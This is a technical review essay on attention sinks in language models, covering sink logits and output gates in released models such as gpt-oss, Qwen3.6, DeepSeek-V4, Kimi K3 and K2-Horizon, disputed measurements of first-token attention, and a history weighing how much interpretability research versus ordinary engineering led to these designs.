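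Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on sinks to adjust how attention spreads over the text, and that the sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the position encoding. Changing the rotation changes the attention score on the first token, whereas the gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, which YaRN affects less directly. They call this a possible explanation and acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect performance on longer texts. They also don't report attention maps for the extended models, which would show whether the sink weakens or spreads as performance collapses.

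### A failed replication in very small models

Qiu and colleagues' evidence stops at 128,000 tokens, while some models now accept a million. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* introduced SinkProbe, a set of measurements for checking such models, and tested it on models of about a million parameters trained on a laptop. These had eight layers and a vocabulary of 70 symbols, and their training texts were 96 tokens long. Their main task was to find the value that belonged to a given key among filler symbols, and they also had to predict every next symbol.

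The first token received 31.6% of attention in the ordinary model and 26.1% in the gated one, averaged over three training runs each. The three ordinary runs, which differed only in their random starting point, gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The 5.5-point difference is too small to be meaningful given that spread, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. The gate did cut the average peak activation by about half, from 74.9 to 36.2.

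The small models didn't show the effect because they hadn't learned to use their gates. Their gate values averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen team's 15-billion-parameter model, so the gates stayed mostly open. A gate starts out half open and has to learn when to close. The small models trained on about 2.3 million tokens, while the Qwen team used 400 billion.

The SinkProbe result is very weak evidence about large models. Gates removed most sinks in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and even in Zuhri and colleagues' briefly trained model with 340 million parameters. The SinkProbe models also did little better than chance on their task. The ordinary models found the right value 32% of the time and the gated ones 28%, while picking a value from the text at random would score 25%. The SinkProbe researchers write that their gate never became sparse enough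 for the test to count against the published result.

When the ordinary model was trained only to answer the final question, without predicting the other symbols, the first token's share of attention dropped from 31.6% to 4.9%. All three runs were within half a percentage point of one another, and the model solved the task equally well. Most of the filler was unpredictable, so a model that has to make a prediction at every position often has nothing useful to attend to. Heads need somewhere to put their attention in these cases, and that need largely goes away when the loss excludes those positions.

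## Released models with sink logits or gates, and whether their sinks went away

Most of the evidence on sink logits and gates comes from experimental models, but since August 2025 several companies have built one or the other into models they released. Three claims about these models are easy to confuse: that their heads have an explicit way to attend to nothing, that their first-token sinks are gone, and that they handle long texts better as a result. The developers' documents are mostly enough to establish the first claim. The second requires measurements on the released weights, and the third requires a comparison with the same model trained without the mechanism.

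### Which models have them

The table lists open models for which a description of the mechanism gives more than its name.

| Model | Released | Mechanism | Layers that have it | Reason given, and earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Sink logit | All | Lets a head attend to no token; cites off-by-one attention and attention sinks |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 2025 | Output gate | Softmax attention layers | Non-linearity, sparse outputs, weaker sinks; rests on the Qwen team's own experiments |
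| DeepSeek-V4 | By April 2026 | Sink logit | Compressed attention layers | Absorbs attention when nothing matches strongly |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Output gate | 24 of 93 | "Attention selectivity"; the announcement cites no earlier work |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | Output gate with sparse attention | 24 of 93 | Gate kept from Kimi K3 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (Institute of Foundation Models) | November 2026 | Softplus output gate | All | More expressive attention; cites Qiu and colleagues and older work on gating |

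Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from the end of 2025, has a sink logit, and Step 3.5 Flash has a gate for each head. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B has gates on both its local and global attention, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

Qiu and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next uses the most effective of their output gates, which in their experiments was the per-channel gate. Fu and colleagues instead describe Qwen3-Next as having one gate value per head. They also list Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated models.

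### DeepSeek-V4: a sink logit for compressed attention

A sink logit is more useful in DeepSeek-V4 than in most models because of how the model shortens its cache. Its compressed sparse attention merges the cached keys and values of every few consecutive tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). An indexer then picks the entries that best match the current token, and the main attention reads only those.

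Using one vector as both key and value makes it hard for a real token to be a no-op sink. In an ordinary model, the first token's key attracts attention while its value adds almost nothing, and one vector can't easily do both. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of notes on the architecture, the model also normalizes the entries, so none of them can be close to zero. A head could still use a compressed entry as a sink if the head's output matrix discarded what that entry adds, but a sink logit is simpler. The notes explain the sink logit more generally, as a way to absorb attention when there is no strong match.

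Selecting entries should also keep the sink logit from weakening as irrelevant text accumulates. When the indexer always passes on the same number of entries, the softmax denominator no longer grows with the text.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: gates where softmax remains

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026 and released its weights later that month. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 24 of gated multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores keys and values in compressed form. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of the SGLang serving system, the layers repeat in groups of three KDA layers followed by one MLA layer, with an extra MLA layer at the end. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access their context, reports the same pattern in the smaller Kimi-Linear-48B,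 where 7 of 27 layers attend to the whole text.

A head in a KDA layer doesn't store a key and value for every token. It keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size, updates it with each new token, and reads it with the current query:

$$o = S^\top q.$$

Attention weights in KDA layers don't have to add up to 1, so there is no surplus for a sink to take up. These layers also have an output gate. The first-token sink can therefore form only in K3's MLA layers, about a quarter of the total, whether or not their gates work as intended.

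The model has so few MLA layers to save memory. SGLang estimates that a million-token request would need about 105 GB on one processor if all 93 layers used MLA. With 24 MLA layers, it needs about 27 GB, plus about 54 MB for the KDA layers. The KDA memory does not grow with the length of the text.

In its announcement, Kimi (2026) gives "attention selectivity" as the benefit of the gate on the MLA layers and does not mention sinks. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions neither the gate nor sinks.

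Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers and changes the other 24. Raschka describes the new layers as using a gated form of DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, or about 0.2% of the positions in a million-token text. A query can attend to the first token only if the indexer selects it. If the first token receives little attention in K3.1 Pro, the cause could be the gate or the indexer, and an attention map wouldn't show which.

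### K2-Horizon: a gate that can also amplify

The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes six open models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Only one of them, the 36B-A4B, has an attention gate. It is a per-channel gate like the Qwen team's, but uses the softplus function in place of the sigmoid:

$$\text{softplus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right), \qquad \beta = \ln 2.$$

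With this $\beta$ the formula simplifies to $\log_2(1 + 2^x)$. The two gates compare as follows:

| Input to the gate | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Softplus | 0.006 | 0.087 | 1 | 4.09 |

At the start of training, when the gate's inputs are near 0, a sigmoid gate halves the attention output, while a softplus gate leaves it unchanged. Later, the softplus gate can amplify the output as well as reduce it. The K2 Team's argument for allowing amplification is theoretical. It relies on an earlier proof that gated attention with one head can do as much as attention with many heads. The proof requires a gate that can exceed 1, which a sigmoid never does.

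Their explanation of the gate does not mention sinks. The softplus gate should still let heads work without them, because it can get close to zero for some tokens and not others, which was the property that mattered in both sets of gate ablations. It needs a more negative input than a sigmoid gate to get equally close to zero. A sigmoid gate reaches 0.018 at an input of −4, while the softplus gate needs about −6.3.

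The K2 Team cites Qiu and colleagues' finding that a SiLU gate, which also has no upper limit, did slightly worse than the sigmoid, but argues that the sigmoid's upper limit reduces expressiveness.

### Models with neither

Ordinary softmax attention is still common. Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 use it, and Fu and colleagues describe it as the design of most open models. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was released in the same month as the gated 36B-A4B, and its listed changes include neither a gate nor a sink logit. In the K2 Team's own tests, it came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks against four open models of the same period, so these mechanisms are not necessary for a strong open model by the standards of late 2026.

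Four of the K2-Horizon models also have normalization layers that split each hidden state into groups and rescale each group separately. This is meant to stabilize training, but it could also affect sinks. In Llama-2-7B, ordinary normalization helps create the sink, because a massive activation makes it shrink every other number in the first token's vector almost to zero. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has vectors of the same length, 4,096, split into four groups of 1,024. One massive activation would shrink only the other 1,023 numbers in its group, and the remaining 3,072 would keep their usual size. The first token's key would then vary more from text to text, which might make it a worse sink. This prediction comes from the formula, and measuring attention in these models could test it.

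Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the attention designs of their strongest closed models, so outsiders don't know how widely those models use sink logits or gates. OpenAI has used sink logits at a large scale in gpt-oss, but that doesn't mean its closed models have them.

### gpt-oss still attends to its first token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, mostly in the middle layers. The proportion of heads with a sink jumped up and down from one layer to the next. They think this is because layers that attend only to a window of 128 tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text. They also measured gpt-oss-120b, but on a single school mathematics problem, so the evidence for the larger model is limited.

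Fu and colleagues report the opposite. On samples of 2,000 tokens, their attention maps of models with sink logits or gates show no sink. Part of the disagreement may come from which layers and text lengths each group looked at. In a layer with a 128-token window, only the first 128 tokens of a text can attend to the first one. Even if every one of them gave it all of their attention, the first-token share over a text of $T$ tokens could not exceed

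$$\alpha_1 \leq \frac{128}{T}.$$

For a text of 2,000 tokens, the limit is 0.064. Above 426 tokens it falls below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so no head in a windowed layer can count as having a sink, whatever the model has learned. Averaging a measurement over all layers mixes the effect of the window with the effect of the sink logit.

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) measure gpt-oss only at its full-attention layers. Those layers keep giving the first token some attention, while in the windowed layers that attention falls to zero once the first token is outside the window.

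They also tested whether changes in the hidden states affect the sink. After layer 10 had finished its attention, they altered the 32 largest singular values of the hidden states, which describe how strongly the tokens differ along the main directions of variation, and measured sink strength in the full-attention layers 11, 13 and 15. Pushing the singular values one way or the other along a direction learned from other prompts changed sink strength by 0.056, with the same sign on all 30 test prompts. Random changes of the same size had effects between −0.055 and 0.055 in 95% of cases, so the consistent sign is more convincing than the size of the effect. The experiment works only because these layers still attend to the first token.

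gpt-oss-20b also uses its sink logits. Fu and colleagues calculated the share of attention that each head leaves to real tokens, and in many heads it was very small because most of the attention went to the sink logit. Elsewhere, the model keeps some of the old sink behaviour.

### Why the first token might keep its role

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesize that gpt-oss still has first-token sinks because a sink logit has no value vector. A head that needs to add a constant vector would still have to take it from a real token, and the first token is the obvious choice.

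Two earlier findings weigh against this hypothesis. The trained bias that gpt-oss adds to its values gives the model at least some of the ability it is supposed to lack. And in Gu and colleagues' small models, adding an extra key with its value fixed at zero completely removed the sink from the first token. If the hypothesis were right, some sinks should have remained on the first token in those models too.

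The more important difference may be that a query can raise the score of Gu and colleagues' extra key but not that of a fixed sink logit. For some heads, raising the first token's score may therefore still be easier. In the short training runs by Zuhri and colleagues, too, some heads kept a first-token sink despite having a sink logit.

Setting the first token's value vector to zero in the full-attention layers of gpt-oss would help decide between the two explanations. This should damage the model if heads take a constant from that vector, and should change little if they only use the token to stay idle.

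### Qwen3.6 forms sinks for some texts, and only briefly

Yang and Song also measured Qwen3.6-27B, which has a gate. Only 16 of its 64 layers attend to the whole text, one in every four. They count a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, leaving out the first 16 tokens of the text. This is a demanding test, since it needs half of the heads in a layer to agree. On texts of 256 tokens, the newer model compares with its ungated predecessors as follows:

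| Model | Gate | Texts in which a sink forms | Layer where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | No | 429 of 500 | 4 |
| Qwen3 | No | At least 499 of 500 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 27 of 50 | 15, 47, 55 or 59 |

In the older models, sinks appear at the same depth in nearly every text. In Qwen3.6, they appear in about half of the texts and at very different depths. They are also short-lived. Of the 27 texts that formed a sink, only five still had one at the next full-attention layer. At layer 15, for example, 11 of the 50 texts had a sink, and at layer 19, the next layer with full attention, none did. At layer 47, 11 texts had a sink, five of which had also had one at layer 15, and at layer 51 none did.

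The result depends on text length. With 64 tokens, sinks formed in 45 of the 50 texts. With 256 tokens, counting only the attention of tokens from the 65th onwards, they formed in 17 of 45. Yang and Song didn't test texts of many thousands of tokens, which matter most for the claims about long contexts.

Qiu and colleagues write that their gated experimental models have no attention sink, and Fu and colleagues count Qwen3.6 among the models without one. Yang and Song, however, found strong sinks in a few layers of Qwen3.6 for some texts. These findings don't necessarily conflict. Qiu and colleagues averaged the first-token share over all layers of their 15-billion-parameter model and got 4.8%, and an average like that can be low even if a few layers have strong sinks. So the gated Qwen models have much weaker sinks than the ungated ones, but Qwen3.6 still has some.

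The gate may not be the only cause of the reduction. Qwen3.6 differs from Qwen3 in many other ways, including the 48 layers that don't attend to the whole text. A clean comparison would need a version of the same model without the gate.

Attention maps are also less informative in a gated model, because a nearly closed gate discards a head's output whichever token the head attends to. Such a gate also passes back almost no gradient, so training does little to move the attention elsewhere. Some of the sinks that Yang and Song found could be left over for this reason. Their measure uses only the attention weights. Multiplying each head's first-token share by its gate value would separate these leftover sinks from the ones that still affect the model.

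### What is known about the other models

Outside groups have measured sinks in some detail only in gpt-oss and Qwen3.6. The evidence on Qwen3-Next consists of Fu and colleagues' finding of no visible sink and the Qwen team's results on its experimental models.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and K2-Horizon 36B-A4B have sink logits or gates, but much less evidence about whether they still have sinks. The Qwen ablations suggest that per-channel gates like K2-Horizon's should remove most sinks, and the gpt-oss results suggest that DeepSeek-V4's sink logit might not. But both predictions are extrapolated from models with other architectures. In K3, for example, each layer's input is a weighted mix of summaries of earlier blocks instead of one running total, so a massive activation from an early layer would reach later blocks only as strongly as they weight the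 summary that contains it.

K2-Horizon is the easiest release in which to check whether sinks went away, because the K2 Team published 69 checkpoints each of the gated 36B-A4B and the ungated 32B, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Researchers could track the share of attention on the first token throughout training in both models. But they couldn't attribute a difference to the gate alone, because the 36B-A4B also uses mixtures of experts, including for its attention values.

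### Whether they read long texts better

The only controlled evidence that sink logits or gates improve reading of long texts at scale comes from Qiu and colleagues' experimental models. The gate helped little within the length the models were trained on, but it helped a great deal after the researchers stretched the position encoding with YaRN. How much a released model benefits therefore depends on how its developers extended its context.

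gpt-oss is the closest case. OpenAI used YaRN to extend its full-attention layers to 131,072 tokens, so an exit from softmax could have helped in the way it did for the Qwen team. But gpt-oss has a sink logit, and the Qwen team tested a gate. In Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval experiments, adding a sink logit helped only a little on one task and hurt at most sizes on another. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of gpt-oss that has no sink logits.

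The K2 Team extended the 36B-A4B's context by training it on texts of 32,000, then 128,000, then 512,000 tokens, raising the base of the rotary encoding along the way. This resembles the part of the Qwen experiment in which the gate made little difference. At the end of pre-training, the 36B-A4B trailed the ungated 32B by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks, with about a seventh of the active parameters, but those benchmarks use short texts.

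The YaRN result can't apply to Kimi K3, because K3 has no rotary encoding to stretch. Its MLA layers have no position encoding, and information about token order comes from the KDA layers, where older information decays as new tokens arrive. K3 does handle long inputs well, scoring 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, with a million-token context and no summarizing of old material. But that score reflects the whole system, including the KDA layers, the training data and the reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Moonshot has not said how much of it comes from the gate.

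## How much of the credit belongs to the interpretability observation

Kept sink tokens, sink logits and gated attention could have come from interpretability research or from ordinary engineering. Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's attention weights, value vectors or activations to explain something it does, and they may then design a change based on the explanation. In ordinary engineering, developers try variants, measure speed or prediction quality, and keep whatever scores better, whether or not they know why it works.

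Most projects mix the two, so the useful test is whether a technique would have arrived at about the same time without the observation. The longer the technique would have been delayed, the more credit the observation deserves. It deserves none for explaining a technique that already worked. A citation shows that developers knew of earlier work, but not that they started from it. Several groups saw the same pattern independently, so the test has to suppose that none of them had seen it, not just that one paper was missing.

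### Four years in which nobody used the pattern

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described the pattern in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token, and separator tokens mark the end of each part of its input. The researchers ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through the model and recorded the attention of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. Evenly spread attention would have given the two separators in a 128-token passage 1/64 of the total.

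Clark and colleagues speculated from the behavior of individual heads that attention to separators is a no-op, which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, the object of a verb attends to that verb, while words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. If separators instead collected a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, they should attend to the whole passage, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

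They supported the idea with gradients, which measure how much the model's training loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if one attention weight changed slightly. For a head with the output $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j,$$

so it is small when token $j$ has a short value vector, or one that points in a direction the loss doesn't depend on. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, these gradients were very small. The separators thus had both features of an attention sink, four years before the term existed.

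*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, brought the no-op idea to the wider field. It also notes that many studies of attention left out the special tokens and looked only at links between words. Some researchers had already found that attention to special tokens looks much weaker once the weights are multiplied by the lengths of the vectors they apply to. Researchers later used the same check to distinguish sinks from tokens whose values matter.

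Yet the earliest redesigns of softmax attention that Qiu and colleagues list in their review of work on sinks date from 2023. Researchers already had an explanation for the pattern, but they probably didn't redesign attention sooner because the pattern did BERT no visible harm. Every input contained BERT's separators, texts were short, and no software dropped tokens from a cache.

### Quantization gave the pattern a cost

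The problem came from quantization. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), who worked at the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, wanted to store both the weights and the activations of transformers in 8 bits, which allow 256 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, a few extreme activations force them too far apart to represent the other activations accurately. In their ordinary BERT, the largest number in the attention outputs was about 735 on average. Even if the levels only had to cover 0 to 735, they would be 2.9 apart, and rounding would turn every number below about 1.4 into zero.

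Most earlier remedies adapted the storage format to the extreme values, but Bondarenko and colleagues asked why models produce them. They ran a standard test set through BERT and recorded every output of the late feed-forward blocks that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. More than 97% of these outliers were at separators, full stops and commas. The channel with the most outliers belonged to the third head, so they plotted that head's attention weights and values. The head gave nearly all its attention to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small. An image model showed the same behaviour on uninformative background patches, although the values there were not as close to zero. They note that their finding agrees with Clark and colleagues' reading, but they reached it by tracing the outliers back to the head.

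They link the outliers to this no-op behaviour. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so some unwanted content always leaks through, and training keeps pushing the scores further apart to reduce the leak. To leave only 1% of the attention for 127 other tokens with equal scores, one token's score must be about 9.4 higher than theirs, and to leave 0.1%, about 11.8 higher. The normalization step before attention shrinks extreme values, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to produce a very large number for the gap to survive. The outliers therefore tend to grow as training continues.

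Both redesigns follow from this account. Clipped softmax can return exact zeros without a large gap between scores, and a gate can shut off a head directly. Clipped softmax also allowed a test of the account, because it has one setting that cuts small weights to zero and another that rounds large weights up to one. If heads need exact zeros, only the first should help. With the first setting alone, BERT's largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and its perplexity after conversion to 8 bits fell from 1,294 to 4.55. With the second alone, the largest activation was 741 and the 8-bit perplexity was 1,469.

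They then trained several kinds of model with each design. The perplexities are comparable only within a model, and the image model's figures are the percentage of images it classified correctly.

| Model | Precision | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (perplexity) | Full | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| | 8-bit | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M (perplexity) | Full | 15.84 | 16.29 | 15.55 |
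| | 8-bit | 21.18 | 37.20 | 16.02 |
| OPT-1.3B (perplexity) | Full | 12.13 | – | 12.21 |
| | 8-bit | 989.6 | – | 29.95 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | Full | 80.75% | 80.89% | 81.01% |
| | 8-bit | 69.24% | 79.77% | 79.82% |

The gate helped every model after quantization, although the largest still lost a lot of quality. Clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not say why. One possible reason is that OPT, unlike BERT, has a causal mask. Spreading attention evenly brings every weight below the cut-off only if there are enough tokens, and early tokens in OPT can attend to only a few.

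At full precision the gains were small and inconsistent, and the three researchers warned against assuming they would carry over to larger models. Their gate added less than 0.009% to BERT's parameters, because each head computed its gate value from only its own 64 numbers of the hidden state.

### The summer of 2023

Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator grew out of this work. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, point to the Qualcomm paper Miller cites, which explains that heads attend to punctuation when they have nothing to add. Xiao and colleagues also trace the proposal to observations about quantization outliers.

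The reference list in MIT HAN Lab's retrospective dates Miller's post to 2021, which would make it earlier than everything except Clark and colleagues' paper. That date must be wrong, because the Qualcomm paper appeared in June 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists an implementation of Miller's formula created on 24 July 2023, so the post dates from June or July of that year.

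Researchers working on images reached a related fix. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) deals with tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest. MIT HAN Lab describes these tokens as uninformative background patches that the model reuses as scratchpads, and says the work was done at Meta in the same summer as Xiao's. The paper adds a few trained tokens, called registers, which the model uses during training and inference and drops at the output. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation and sixteen add about 6%.

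Registers spread because of an observation that was only roughly right, and they stayed in use for other reasons after researchers revised the explanation. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) still describes them as dedicated units for internal computation. But *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a single constructed token could replace four trained ones fairly well. The token's updates to other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the original updates (1 would mean the same direction). The paper suggests that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations, and it adds such tokens, untrained, to already trained models. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers in all its models by default, partly because of how they interact with its position encoding.

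The StreamingLLM work began in the summer of 2023, when Xiao, an intern at Meta, was assigned to find out how a language model could handle conversations longer than its training texts. Window attention was the obvious method, but it failed, so Xiao plotted attention maps and found the heavy attention to the first tokens. The name "attention sink" came from graph theory, where a sink is a node that other nodes point to but that points to none. This account dates from 2025 and comes from someone with an interest in the credit, but the 2023 paper gives the same order of events, from the jump in perplexity to the attention maps to the fix.

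| Date | Researchers | Problem | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Clark and colleagues | Describing BERT's heads | Nothing |
| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues | Storing activations in 8 bits | Clipped softmax, per-head gate |
| June or July 2023 | Evan Miller | Outliers that hinder quantization | 1 added to the softmax denominator |
| August 2023 | Han and colleagues | Texts beyond the trained length | First tokens kept, distances capped |
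| September 2023 | *Vision Transformers Need Registers* | Unusually long vectors in image models | Extra trained tokens |
| September 2023 | Xiao and colleagues | Endless text with fixed memory | First tokens kept, learned sink token |

Su and colleagues divide research on sinks into three waves: practical use from 2023, explanation from 2024 and redesign from 2025. The dates in the table only partly fit this scheme, because Bondarenko and colleagues explained the behaviour and redesigned attention to remove it in June 2023, three months before the StreamingLLM paper.

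### What engineers already had

Some of these calculations predate all the 2023 work. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.multihead_attention*, part of a toolkit for training translation and language models, contains two optional settings that give every head something extra to attend to. `add_bias_kv` appends a trained key and value to those of the real tokens, which is the same calculation as the key-value biases that Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024. `add_zero_attn` appends a key and value made of zeros, which has the same effect as the 1 that Miller adds to the softmax denominator.

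Version 0.7.0 of the toolkit had both settings, and PyTorch's attention module has them too. PyTorch introduced that module in version 1.1.0, dated 30 April 2019 in a GitLab copy of its repository. The settings probably came with the module, in which case any developer could have switched on a zero sink several weeks before Clark and colleagues published. PyTorch's documentation doesn't explain the purpose of either setting, and both are off by default.

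One Hacker News commenter objected that the method had been in PyTorch for years and that people who tried it found it "doesn't work as well". Another reported seeing it used in practice several times. Anonymous comments are weak evidence about what developers had tried, but the default setting and the lack of any explanation are consistent with the option being little used.

Extra trained tokens have a precedent too. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) traces registers back to Memory Transformer, an earlier language model with trainable memory tokens. Longformer, a 2020 model for long documents, combined window attention with a few chosen tokens that every other token could attend to, such as the question in a question-answering task. And llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers, can keep the opening tokens of the prompt when the context fills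 up, so that the model doesn't lose its instructions. Longformer and llama.cpp both keep tokens available because of their content.

Gating is the oldest precedent, and Qiu and colleagues trace it to the LSTM, a 1997 network that uses gates to control what it keeps from one step to the next, and to Highway Networks, which put gates between layers in 2015. Since 2020, many language models have used gates in their feed-forward blocks. Several alternatives to softmax attention also gate their outputs, including FLASH (2022) and RetNet (2023).

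### Kept sink tokens

The strongest case for crediting interpretability is the work that started the subject, in which attention maps revealed why ordinary language models failed under window attention and led directly to the fix. Han and colleagues, who reached nearly the same fix a month earlier, also examined the model's attention scores and hidden states. Nobody is known to have found the fix first by trial and error.

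An engineer might argue that nobody needed the attention maps. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, perplexity jumped as soon as the first token left the cache, well before the text reached the trained length, so the loss of that token was almost the only thing that had changed. A curve of perplexity against text length is enough to suggest that the first token matters, and testing this takes a few lines of code and no training. The experiment with line breaks, which showed that the content of the first tokens hardly matters, also measured perplexity.

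This reply is largely right about what was possible but weaker about what people would have done. The perplexity curve doesn't show what is special about the first token, and other explanations were just as plausible. For example, the cached keys were computed when tokens that had since been evicted were still in context, which might have suggested recomputing them. Recomputing the window does work, so an engineer who tried it first would have had a good but slow method and less reason to keep looking. The attention maps pointed to the faster fix of keeping the first tokens in the cache.

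Developers could also have arrived at the method by accident. Chat software has good reason to keep the opening instructions, as llama.cpp's option does. Developers who kept a long system prompt in a sliding cache for its content would also have kept the sink, and the model would have worked. They might not have noticed anything to explain. The method would then have spread as a way of preserving instructions, without the knowledge that one to four tokens are enough and that line breaks work almost as well.

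The three years between Longformer and StreamingLLM are weak evidence that the fix was hard to find. Models like Longformer train with their windows, so they had no failure to repair, and few people wanted to stream endless text through an ordinary model before chatbots became popular. Once they did, two groups published the fix within about a month of each other, which suggests that demand led to the fix and that a third group would have found it before long if they hadn't. If nobody had looked inside the models, a delay of several months to a year seems more likely than one of many years.

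Xiao's work counts as an application of interpretability because its method was to inspect a model's internals and base a design on what they showed, even though its motive was to keep a chatbot running. The motive does matter for the broader claim that studying models out of curiosity leads to better techniques. Clark and colleagues' study was driven by curiosity, and its no-op idea changed no architecture for four years. The idea became useful within months once researchers had a quantization failure or a streaming failure to explain.

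The two groups explained the failure differently but arrived at nearly the same cache, so knowing that the first tokens were special was enough to design it. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people were already using sinks for streaming, cache optimization, faster inference and quantization while a deep understanding was "still lacking". The detailed research on how sinks form came after the practice of keeping sink tokens in the cache, so it did not contribute to that method.

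### Sink logits

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites work on both. MIT HAN Lab says the card "explicitly attributes" the design to the StreamingLLM work, but the card only notes a resemblance. That leaves open whether the designers started from either idea, combined them, or arrived at the bias on their own and looked up related work when writing the card.

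The formula itself suggests Miller's influence more than StreamingLLM's. A sink logit replaces the 1 in Miller's formula with a trained number, whereas Xiao and colleagues recommend training future models with a learned sink token. Their disappointing results with Miller's formula might well have led a reader to try a trained constant next, but anyone who had read Miller's post could have taken the same step.

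An interpretability observation may still lie behind OpenAI's design. Miller drew on Bondarenko and colleagues, quantization researchers who designed their changes after tracing outliers to idle heads. Those steps are supported, but the only evidence that OpenAI drew on Miller is the word "similar". If it did, most of the credit belongs to the quantization researchers' reading of attention maps, and the discovery of sinks in streaming happened in parallel.

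The main evidence for giving the observation less credit is the older software settings, which let developers add a zero sink or a trained key and value from 2019 on. A developer who tried these settings in a large training run might have found that they helped, and a trained constant is a natural simplification of both. OpenAI also had its own reason to experiment, because a sink logit is especially useful in windowed layers. The gpt-oss model card says that the model alternates windowed and full attention "following GPT-3", so the company had used windowed layers for about five years.

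That argument explains how engineers could have found the sink logit, but not why they adopted it when they did. The settings were in a standard library for four years, and apparently few people used them. Every open model known to have a sink logit came out after the 2023 papers, which gave developers a reason to turn the settings on. The timing suggests that the papers encouraged adoption, but over the same years models also became larger, contexts became longer, and storing models at low precision became routine. Each of these changes gave developers an engineering reason to want a sink logit.

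MIT HAN Lab speculates that the sink logit may help gpt-oss tolerate having most of its parameters stored in about 4.25 bits each. If OpenAI added the sink logit for that reason, the design would come directly from the line of research that Bondarenko and colleagues began. But OpenAI describes the storage format and the attention design in separate parts of the model card and does not connect them. It also trained the model further with the compact format in place, which is another way to make a model tolerate it.

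It is also unknown when OpenAI designed its sink logits. The company may have used them in earlier closed models, possibly before any of the 2023 papers. The published observations probably helped sink logits spread, at least among the developers who followed OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can say whether those observations gave OpenAI the idea without an account from the designers or the dates of the internal experiments.

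### Gated attention

Two groups used nearly the same gate formula for different reasons. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues designed a sigmoid gate on each head's output because they had concluded from attention maps that heads need a way to add nothing. Two years later, Qiu and colleagues tested a sigmoid gate in the same place to find out what gating contributes on its own.

Qiu and colleagues studied gating because earlier work had not separated its effect from those of other design changes. SwitchHead, a design from 2024, uses sigmoid gates to choose among several versions of parts of an attention head. When Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of versions to one, leaving the gate nothing to choose between, much of the improvement remained. They saw a similar problem in a sparse attention design from DeepSeek, which combined a gate with sparsity. Their questions were about benchmark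 gains, and they set out to answer them by comparing variants on perplexity, test scores and training stability.

Qiu and colleagues considered attention sinks only after their per-channel gate had achieved the best perplexity. They found that the best gates were nearly closed most of the time, guessed that closed gates might filter out irrelevant context and so weaken the sink, and measured attention to the first token to check. Other gates that left a strong sink in place still achieved much of the per-channel gate's improvement. Weakening the sink therefore explains only part of the gain, and this explanation can't have produced the technique because it came after the gate was chosen.

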